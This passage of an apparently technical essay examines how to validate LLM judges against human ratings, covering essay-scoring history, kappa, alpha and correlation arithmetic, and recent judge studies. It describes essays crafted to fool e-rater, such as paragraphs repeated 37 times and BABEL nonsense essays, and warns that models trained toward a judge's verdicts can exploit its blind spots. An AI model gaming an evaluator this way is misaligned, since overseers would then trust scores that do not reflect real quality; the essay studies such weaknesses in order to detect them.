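Attali and Burstein compared e-rater's score on one essay with the human score on another by the same student, using almost 2,000 students who had written two essays each. After correcting for the unreliability of both scores, they estimated a correlation of 0.97 and concluded that e-rater and the graders were measuring virtually the same construct. This is better evidence than agreement on a single essay, because it shows that e-rater's scores reflect something stable about the writer. But a tendency to write long essays may also be stable, and they don't report the same statistic for word count. They also cite a 1979 study in which the corresponding correlation was 0.90 for a multiple-choice test, which involves no writing.

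Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, brought these concerns together in 2012. They ask for five kinds of evidence:

- the program's capabilities suit the purpose of the test
- its scores agree with human scores
- its scores relate as expected to independent measures
- the results hold across different tasks and versions of the test
- the consequences are acceptable for test takers as a whole and for subgroups

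*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) summarises the numerical thresholds for which the framework is best known. The correlation between machine and human scores, or a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, should be at least 0.70. Agreement between the machine and a human should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans, and the average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. The 0.70 threshold is based on the idea that the program should account for about half the variance in scores, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. But half is in the middle of Perelman's range for the share of variance that length explains on 25-minute essays, so a word count alone could meet the 0.70 threshold.

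The thresholds can also hide poor predictions. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in average scores. On that item, the program's scores removed only 25% of the error that would result from predicting the same average score for everyone. (The target here is the score an answer would get if many graders rated it and someone took the mean.)

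Of the five kinds of evidence, people still cite agreement first. MI's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing*, which covers an Australian school test, calls PEG's scores equivalent to human scores based on correlation, weighted kappa and agreement rates. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, observe that researchers typically study the meaning of automated scores by comparing them with human ratings at a single point in time. The other kinds of evidence can reveal problems that overall agreement misses. For instance, Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examine notable differences between e-rater's and human raters' average scores for certain demographic groups on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE),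 a graduate admissions test.

### Essays written to fool the scorer

Another way to find out what a scorer responds to is to try to fool it. Powers, Burstein and colleagues did this for ETS in *Stumping E-Rater* (2001). Burstein had led the team that first developed e-rater. The researchers invited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers then scored the same essays.

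According to a summary by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, the human readers were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater was within one point of them only 65% of the time. It was more likely to score too high than too low. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes an essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. The essay received the highest possible score from e-rater and the lowest from the human readers.

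The writers were trying to break e-rater, so the 65% doesn't estimate how it would do on ordinary essays. The study shows that e-rater's agreement with human graders depended on students writing in good faith. A validation set of ordinary essays couldn't have revealed this, because almost nobody in it would have pasted the same paragraphs 37 times. ETS later fixed the problem with repeated paragraphs.

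It didn't fix all of them. Perelman later used BABEL, a program that generates nonsense essays from a few keywords. He submitted 19 pairs of these essays to an ETS practice service that imitates the GRE writing test, lengthening some by shuffling together paragraphs from two essays. Every essay scored at least 4 on the 1-to-6 scale, and some scored 6. The practice service lacked a safeguard that Zhang describes on the real GRE, where ETS used e-rater only to check a human grader's score and called in another grader if the two differed too much. Zhang considered e-rater acceptable as the only scorer for low-stakes practice, but not yet for high-stakes decisions.

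### Where the comparison with LLM judges holds

The main difference is that e-rater counted features, whereas an LLM judge's verdict depends on what the text means. Zhang lists things the programs of 2013 couldn't assess directly, including the quality of an argument, critical thinking and whether a claim is true. LLM judges can respond to all of these, if imperfectly, and a current one would be unlikely to give top marks to 37 copies of the same paragraphs. Length affects LLM judges too, but the essay results don't show that word count would predict their scores as well as it predicted e-rater's. Researchers need to measure that separately.

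Agreement with human raters can also be somewhat better evidence of validity for an LLM judge than it was for most essay scorers. Developers usually chose a scorer's weights to match human scores, so some of the agreement was built in. If someone writes a rubric for an LLM judge and then finds that the judge matches new human labels, the agreement is stronger evidence because the rubric wasn't fitted to those labels. This advantage shrinks if they kept rewriting the rubric until agreement on those labels was high.

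The lesson of the word count doesn't depend on how e-rater worked, so it still applies to LLM judges. A scorer can agree well with people on ordinary responses without measuring most of what they care about, and the agreement may fall sharply once someone has a reason to exploit the difference. In essay scoring that was a student who wanted a better grade, and with LLM judges it could be a developer who trains a model to get good verdicts, even if nobody intends to cheat.

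LLM judges are also harder to inspect than e-rater. Perelman could object to e-rater's use of word length because ETS had published the feature, and Ben-Simon and Bennett could compare its weights with the weights that experts wanted. An LLM judge has no such list of features, and the explanation it writes may not reflect what produced the verdict. It may also give the same essay different scores on different runs, which e-rater did not do.

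For these reasons, recent work on validity arguments for essay scoring by generative AI calls for more extensive evidence than feature-based programs needed. It also discusses combining scores from several AI systems to cover more of the construct when there are no human ratings. This would help only if the systems missed different parts of it, but in *SciIntBench* the two judges' disagreements with the human label were mostly on the same responses.

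## What agreement and correlation coefficients measure

When evaluators say that an LLM judge agrees with humans, they may mean that it gives the same labels or only that it puts the responses in roughly the same order. The coefficient they report usually depends on the rating format. Li and colleagues report that researchers in medical studies commonly use Cohen's kappa for categories and Pearson's or Spearman's correlation for continuous scores. One judge can score higher than another on one of these coefficients and lower on a different one.

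### Two judges and eight answers

Suppose a person and two LLM judges score the same eight answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Lenient judge | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Erratic judge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The lenient judge always scores one point higher than the person. The erratic judge gives the same score as the person on seven answers but is far off on the eighth.

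**Percent agreement** is the share of answers that get the same score from both raters. It is 0% for the lenient judge and 87.5% for the erratic one.

**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement the two raters would reach if they assigned scores at random but used each score as often as they did. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each score and adding up the products gives pₑ. The person gave each of the scores 1 to 4 to a quarter of the answers, and the erratic judge gave them to 3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8. So pₑ is 0.25, and the erratic judge's kappa is (0.875 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.83. The lenient judge's kappa is −0.23, because it matches the person less often than it would by chance.

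**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data, whichever answers they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. If disagreement is the squared difference between scores, the lenient judge has a Dₒ of 1 and a Dₑ of 3.2, so alpha is 0.69. The erratic judge's single three-point error counts as 9, which lowers its alpha to 0.57. Alpha can also be calculated for more than two raters and when some ratings are missing.

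**Pearson's correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The x's are the person's scores, the y's are the judge's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Because the formula subtracts each rater's average, adding a point to all of one rater's scores doesn't change the correlation. **Spearman's correlation** is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it also stays the same if a judge stretches or squeezes the scale without changing the order of the scores.

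| Coefficient | Lenient judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 87.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.83 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Which judge is better depends on how its scores are used. The lenient judge would be perfect for picking the best two answers. But if a company published every answer that scored at least 4, the person would let through two answers, the lenient judge four and the erratic judge one. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme hypothetical case in which a judge is consistently 0.3 points too harsh and has a correlation of 0.95 with humans but a kappa of only 0.45.

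### The same judge on a different mix of answers

Percent agreement can be high just because one label is common. In an extreme example, one way of loading RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of responses with a known better response in each, puts the better response first in every pair. A judge that always answered "first" would then agree with the labels 100% of the time. Kappa would be zero even for a judge that got 99% of the pairs right, because expected agreement equals observed agreement when the correct label never varies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) randomised the order and found kappas from 0.62 to 0.90 for its 21 judges.

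Less extreme differences in the mix of harmful and harmless answers also affect kappa. The developer's judge in the earlier example missed 5% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. On a half-harmful validation set, it reached 92.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.85. If the developer had instead used a random sample of answers from relatives of its predecessor model, only 2% of them harmful, and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, agreement would have been 90.1% but kappa only 0.25. A judge that called every answer harmless would have reached 98% agreement on that sample, with a kappa of zero.

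The low kappa is a useful warning to the developer, since five out of six flags in that sample would be false alarms. But it doesn't mean that the judge has become worse at recognising harm. The miss rate and the false alarm rate are better measures of that than either coefficient, and anyone who has both can calculate the agreement for a sample with a different share of harmful answers. Even these rates can change if the new answers are harder to judge.

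Correlations also depend on the mix of answers. If the table had included only the four answers that the person scored 3 or 4, the erratic judge's Pearson correlation would have been −0.23 instead of 0.58. The judge would have made the same one mistake, but there would have been no poor answers for it to rank correctly.

### The gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench

For the largest comparison of these measures so far, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026 from 21 models from nine companies. On MT-Bench, the models' raw agreement with humans ranged from 79% to 85%, and their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap of 34 to 41 percentage points "kappa deflation" and present it as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability.

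The arithmetic doesn't support that reading. With 85% agreement, kappa is 0.70 if there are two equally common labels and 0.78 if there are three. At that level of agreement, a kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, which means the labels would have to be very unbalanced, but the paper describes MT-Bench's labels as balanced.

The two figures probably differ because they cover different comparisons. The raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie. Kappa appears to include them, since the paper lists MT-Bench's possible verdicts as A, B and tie, and explains its kappas in terms of three labels. If chance agreement is one in three, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%. Zheng and colleagues found almost the same figure, 66%, for GPT-4 with ties included.

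A fairer comparison uses Zheng and colleagues' own results, where 66% agreement with ties corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, and 85% without ties to about 0.70. Correcting for chance therefore accounts for 15 to 17 points, and roughly half of the gap that Norman and colleagues report comes from dropping the ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap they report is only about 10 points. Chance therefore doesn't explain 37 of the 85 points, though these judges do reach only moderate agreement on MT-Bench when ties are counted.

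The paper's other findings don't depend on this comparison. A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Some of this movement is noise, since neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart in kappa on average and each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.015. But the gap on JudgeBench between Llama's kappa of 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.88 is too large to be noise. Llama predicted which answer people would like about as well as the best judges did, but it was much worse at telling which answer was correct.

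The study also found judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when it repeated the same comparisons (an alpha of 0.992), but it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would be near 50%. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar but milder bias, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none.

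### A lenient judge with a correlation of 0.92

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested a judge on answers whose correct scores were known in advance. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements that a complete answer would contain. Each answer included a random selection of these statements, and Zhu replaced most of the others with sentences that made different claims about the same subtopics. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then marked each checklist statement as present or absent. It returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

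The judge's total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals, and it was wrong about only 4.7% of the individual statements. But nearly all its errors were too lenient, as it accepted 10.4% of the absent statements and rejected just 0.1% of those present. If the checklist had contained the warnings a medical answer needs, this judge would have given credit for about one missing warning in ten. With a pass mark of six statements, its decisions were correct for 90% of the answers, and most of its mistakes would have been undeserved passes.

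Separate error rates also make a judge easier to fix. Zhu found that five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might remove many of the errors.

Without correct scores to compare against, an evaluator might turn to a measure of internal consistency. Zhu examined the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which testers use for sets of yes-or-no items:

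KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/σ²]

K is the number of checklist statements, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with statement j, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that contain one statement tend to contain the others.

The judge's verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.522, and the correct verdicts gave 0.523, so the low coefficient is not evidence of a poor judge. The match is partly a coincidence. Errors scattered at random would have lowered the judge's coefficient to about 0.47, but its errors were concentrated in particular questions and answers, which raised it again.

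In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 for very similar answers to 0.68 for very different ones. Researchers sometimes apply a fixed cut-off to related statistics. For example, Zhu cites a paper that treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, although the measured reliability also depends on the responses. Zhu suggests also calculating the coefficient on the correct labels, which shows what a perfect scorer would get on the same answers.

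### Single responses, prompts and whole models

An evaluator may use an LLM judge to check one response, choose among several responses to a prompt, or compare models by their average scores. Good agreement with human raters on one of these tasks doesn't guarantee good agreement on the others.

Averaging over many responses removes random errors. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with humans on only 66% of single comparisons with ties included, yet the six chatbots' average win rates under GPT-4 closely matched those under human raters. But averaging doesn't remove an error that consistently helps one model. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues thought their data were too limited to show that the judges favoured themselves.

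Human ratings also become more dependable with averaging. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and a panel of three LLM judges rate responses from 25 models on five qualities, such as caution and verbosity. The human raters agreed only modestly about single responses, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Each model's human average combined about 37 ratings. The correlations between these averages and the judges' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.63 across the five qualities, with a mean of 0.51.

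The judges may be better than these moderate correlations suggest, because the human averages were themselves noisy, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62. A perfect judge's expected correlation with these averages is the square root of their reliability, or between 0.56 and 0.79. On ratings of caution, the judges reached 0.63, where a perfect judge would be expected to reach 0.79.

Even with a correlation of this size, the judges and the humans may also be responding to different things. Contreras asked the models to describe their own behaviour and compared the descriptions with the ratings. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but 0.18 with the humans', even though the judges' and humans' ratings had a correlation of 0.59. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only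 just statistically significant, so it is suggestive at best.

Using more judges doesn't make every verdict safe either. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took the majority vote of 17 LLM judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The majority differed from the benchmark's label 34% of the time. Ba and colleagues then used signs such as how much the verdict changed when the answers swapped places to pick out the less risky half of the comparisons, where the error rate was about 20%. An overall agreement figure doesn't show which half a verdict belongs to.

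A judge's scores can correlate with the correct scores across a whole dataset even if the judge can't pick the best of several responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from almost every model and others get bad ones, so scores that reflect only this difference between prompts will still correlate with the correct scores.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. The standard was a quality score already attached to each response in the released data, not a fresh set of human ratings. Landesberg split each score into two parts:

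score = average for the prompt + this response's difference from that average

A response's score can be split into the average score for its prompt and the response's difference from that average. Only the difference helps with choosing between responses to the same prompt, but the prompt averages accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall and 0.27 for the differences. The judge picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice, and achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

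Coarse scoring was part of the reason. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied in two-thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same pairs separately. But direct comparison isn't a dependable fix, because it did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four responses and a limited budget.

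The dataset also had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. A team that padded its validation set with obviously bad responses could therefore report a strong correlation for a judge that is little help in choosing between good ones.

Landesberg thinks overall measures can still be suitable for comparing whole models. Agreement on the models' average scores is suitable, but a correlation over all responses is weaker evidence, because it can be raised by scores that track how hard each prompt is. When every model answers the same prompts, the average for each prompt cancels out, so tracking difficulty doesn't help to compare the models. Evaluators who want to rank models should compare the judge's ranking directly with the human raters' ranking.

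### As good as another human

A kappa of 0.6 might be excellent on a task where people often disagree and poor on one where they rarely do. So accepting a judge if it agrees with humans as well as humans agree with each other is a better rule than any fixed cut-off. The MT-Bench study made this comparison informally, and later researchers turned it into tests.

Han and colleagues had 54 models and three trained annotators score 1,994 answers against reference answers. To pass, a model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 models achieved. Its average kappa with the annotators then had to be no more than one standard deviation below their average kappa with each other, which was about 0.80. Twenty-seven models passed, and four of these agreed with the annotators noticeably better than the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues say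 these four could be more reliable or could be oversimplifying the task. The pass mark is imprecise because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a more careful procedure, which needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 responses:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each response, measure how well the LLM matches the remaining annotators and how well the absent annotator does.
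2. Calculate how often the LLM does at least as well as the absent annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the LLM.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues' test includes an allowance for LLMs being cheaper than human annotators. They set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so an LLM can pass their test while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. A larger allowance for experts makes sense if the aim is to save money on labels, but less sense in a safety evaluation, where the developer may have hired experts because mistakes are dangerous.

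With a simple prompt, none of the six LLMs tested passed on MT-Bench. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of experts on 68% of the comparisons. The sample had only 120 comparisons and three experts, so the test could have failed an LLM that was good enough. The comparisons also included ties, which the 85% and 81% figures from the original MT-Bench study left out.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that works when different people label different responses. It repeatedly draws three human labels per response, replaces one with the LLM's label, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha for the panel falls by more than a small margin. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, the LLM passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed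 on a dataset about persuasion. On DICES-350, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, ten of the eleven models lowered the panel's agreement.

There is good evidence that the rule works when a task has right answers and people occasionally make mistakes. On one of the datasets, which consists of photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

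The rule works less well when people hardly agree, either because they are careless or because they understand the rating differently. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an LLM that answered at random could pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, because replacing one source of noise with another changes little. They recommend using the test only when the humans' alpha is at least 0.2.

Passing the test justifies using the LLM in place of one more annotator from the same pool, on responses like those in the test, but developers usually replace the whole panel. If three people rate each response and one of them tends to overlook missing warnings, the other two can outvote them. If a single LLM judge has the same tendency, no other rater can correct it on any of the 10,000 responses, even if the LLM passed the test as easily as any of the three people would have.

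A pass also doesn't show that the annotators were right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, an LLM that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score on their measure, even where the majority is wrong.

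## Human ratings as the standard of comparison

If most annotators can be wrong about an answer, a judge's agreement with them is only as informative as their ratings are accurate. Evaluators measure the agreement but rarely know the accuracy, and even if they knew both, they could not be sure that the judge measures quality well. Suppose human ratings of medical advice had a correlation of 0.7 with the advice's actual quality, and an LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the human ratings. The correlation between the judge's scores and the advice's actual quality could then be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99.

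### The range that a correlation leaves open

A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, proves the general rule, and an early statistics textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives the same limits. Let C be the construct, H the human ratings and J the judge's scores, all rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r₁ be the correlation between C and H, and r₂ the correlation between H and J. The construct and the judge's scores can each be split into a part that the human ratings predict and a remainder:

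C = r₁H + √(1 − r₁²) · U

J = r₂H + √(1 − r₂²) · V

U and V are also on the standard scale, and neither correlates with H. The correlation between C and J is the average of their product. When the two lines are multiplied out, the terms that pair H with U or V average to zero, which leaves:

corr(C, J) = r₁r₂ + √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)] · corr(U, V)

The correlation between U and V must lie between −1 and 1, so the judge's correlation with the construct lies within r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]. If r₁ is 0.7 and r₂ is 0.8, that range is 0.13 to 0.99.

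U is whatever the human ratings miss about the quality of the advice, and V is the judge's departures from the human ratings. If the two are unrelated, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.56 with quality. If the raters overlook dangerous drug interactions and the judge marks down advice that contains them, the correlation rises above 0.56. If the raters slightly overrate advice written in a confident tone and the judge overrates it even more, the correlation falls below 0.56. Comparing the judge's scores with the human ratings can't show which of these is happening, because it provides no information about U.

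| Humans with construct (r₁) | Judge with humans (r₂) | Lowest | U and V unrelated | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows show that when a judge agrees more closely with imperfect raters, with r₂ rising from 0.8 to 0.9, the worst case improves but the best case gets worse. A judge that matched the raters perfectly would have exactly their correlation with the construct, 0.7.

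The example also implies that the judge and the raters make some of the same mistakes. If their errors in measuring the construct were independent, the correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with the construct. Even a perfect judge would then have a correlation of only 0.7 with the human ratings. For the correlation to reach 0.8, the judge's errors must have a correlation of at least 0.54 with the raters' errors. So when the judge's correlation with the human ratings is higher than the human ratings' correlation with the construct, part of the agreement comes from shared mistakes.

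An LLM judge can reproduce a mistake that most human raters would make, such as trusting a citation without looking it up, but it cannot reproduce one rater's lapse of attention. Hiring more raters would remove only the errors caused by such lapses.

In practice nobody knows r₁, but the reliability of the ratings sets an upper limit on it. In Contreras's comparison of 25 models, that limit was between 0.56 and 0.79, depending on the quality rated. Assuming an r₁ of 0.7 is therefore not especially pessimistic, at least for loosely defined qualities like caution.

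### Answers with more than one reasonable rating

The arithmetic assumes that each response has a correct score. But a sarcastic remark about a religious group may be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and argues that the usual way of collecting labels hides it.

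Most studies use forced choice, in which a rater must pick one label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", even if both seem defensible. Raters can instead be asked for a response set, which contains every label they consider reasonable. When both labels seem reasonable, people and LLMs may choose differently under forced choice.

Suppose raters consider 20 of 100 answers clearly toxic, 60 clearly harmless and 20 ambiguous. When forced to choose, they label the ambiguous answers harmless. Judge A identifies the same 20 answers as ambiguous but labels them toxic as a precaution. Judge B fails to detect the ambiguity, labels all 20 ambiguous answers harmless and also misses five of the clearly toxic ones.

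| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with forced-choice labels | 80% | 95% |
| Agreement with response sets | 100% | 75% |
| Answers found possibly toxic (raters: 40) | 40 | 15 |

An evaluator with only forced-choice labels would pick Judge B. If the company wants to block every answer that a reasonable reader could find toxic, Judge B would let through 25 of the 40 answers it should block. If the company wants to block only clearly toxic answers, using Judge A's forced-choice labels would block 20 too many, but using its response sets would identify the right 20.

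Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. They considered judges used either to decide which outputs to block or to estimate what share of outputs have some property. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

The judges differed widely in how they handled doubtful cases. When rating the fluency of summaries, a judge that picked the negative label under forced choice would also have accepted the positive one with a probability that ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. One forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo on this task, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from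 another, the same judge was best by both criteria.

These losses depend on an assumption about how tolerant human raters are. The datasets contained only forced-choice human labels, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the missing response sets, varying the raters' tolerance over the range they had measured in LLMs. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of human labels with the judge's, did nearly as well as response sets until the simulated tolerance reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Real raters may be below that on some tasks. The problem can occur, but the 31% figure is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

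Evaluators can remedy this with fairly little extra work by adding a well-defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or by collecting both kinds of rating on a small part of the validation set. In the simulations, 100 responses with both kinds of rating recovered most of the benefit.

### What lay raters miss in emotional support

Some answers have a best rating that an ordinary reader is unlikely to give. Developers often hire crowd workers anyway, because they are cheaper and easier to find than clinicians or lawyers. Whether an LLM judge appears valid can therefore depend on who the raters are.

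In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied this in replies to people in distress. They took about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 reply to each one with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a therapist. They focused particularly on endorsement, or agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who was to blame. A reply can comfort someone whose sister forgot their birthday without agreeing that the sister did it out of spite.

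Two annotators from a professional counselling programme, 94 American adults without that training and two LLM judges used versions of the same rubric. The counselling annotators agreed on 30 instances of endorsement in the 60 replies they coded. A majority of the lay raters recognised 18 of these, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). The majority less often saw endorsement where both annotators had marked it absent, agreeing with them in 86% of those cases.

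The judges looked much better when Chi and colleagues compared them with the trained annotators. These are the weighted kappas for endorsement:

| Compared with | Qwen 3.8 Max | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two trained annotators | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Average of the lay raters | 0.40 | 0.34 |

An evaluator with only the lay ratings might have rejected both judges for detecting something the lay raters had missed. The gap between the two rows is large, though they aren't perfectly comparable because the comparison with lay raters covered about 90 replies and the one with trained raters about 60.

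The trained annotators aren't a reliable standard either. Their kappa with each other was only 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The judges' higher figures don't mean they outperformed the annotators, since an average of two people's ratings is easier to match than one person's. With two annotators, it's also hard to tell whether endorsement is difficult to recognise or the rubric is too vague.

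The lay raters also gave the friend and therapist replies nearly the same average score for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Yet across the full set of replies, the friend agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. The raters didn't detectably reward the friend for agreeing more often, but they didn't mark it down either. A developer that relied on their ratings would have no reason to correct a model that sided too readily with its users.

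Endorsement isn't always a fault, since someone who has been treated badly may need to hear that they were. The study also didn't follow users to see whether the agreeable replies harmed them. It does establish that "people found this helpful" and "this reply endorsed the user's story" are separate findings, and that lay ratings are much better evidence for the first than for the second.

### Law students, LLM judges and the human rights court

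Using trained raters doesn't help much if they barely agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court assesses these cases in four steps, including whether the restriction had a basis in law and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's analyses with the court's own reasoning and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively the model had covered each step. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 then rated the analyses in the same way.

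On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09 among the students and 0.41 among the LLM judges. Each judge's Spearman correlation with the students' average rating ranged from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern shared by models rather than human judgement, which makes them reliable but not valid.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. If one student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of roughly 0.23. A judge that perfectly predicted the average rating of a very large group of such students would still be expected to correlate at only about 0.48 with the average of these three. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about two-thirds of that. No statistic calculated from these ratings alone can show whether the judges share a bias or picked up real differences in quality that the students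 rated too noisily to confirm.

Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to a lack of variety in the scores. Most ratings were 4 or 5, and the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the ratings a good standard for judging single analyses. If nearly every analysis gets a 4 or a 5, the ratings contain little information about which ones are better.

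The same ratings are more useful for comparing prompts. The study tried three, and the students and the judges ranked them in the same order, with an expert's step-by-step instructions first. Individual ratings were noisy, but averaging many of them revealed the differences between prompts. Either group's ratings could reasonably be used to choose a prompt, but the human ratings provide almost no support for using a judge to reject individual legal analyses.

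Checking predictions against the court's actual rulings did little to distinguish better analyses from worse ones here. Analyses that predicted the ruling correctly had an average comprehensiveness of 4.27, against 4.20 for the others. Since the court found a violation in 77% of the cases, a model could predict most rulings without any legal reasoning by always predicting a violation.

Other errors were easier to establish. In one case about printouts sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 gave weight to a Turkish court's finding, which the country's Constitutional Court had overturned. A reader with the case file can check this without deciding whether the analysis deserved a 3 or a 4.

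### When human reaction is the construct

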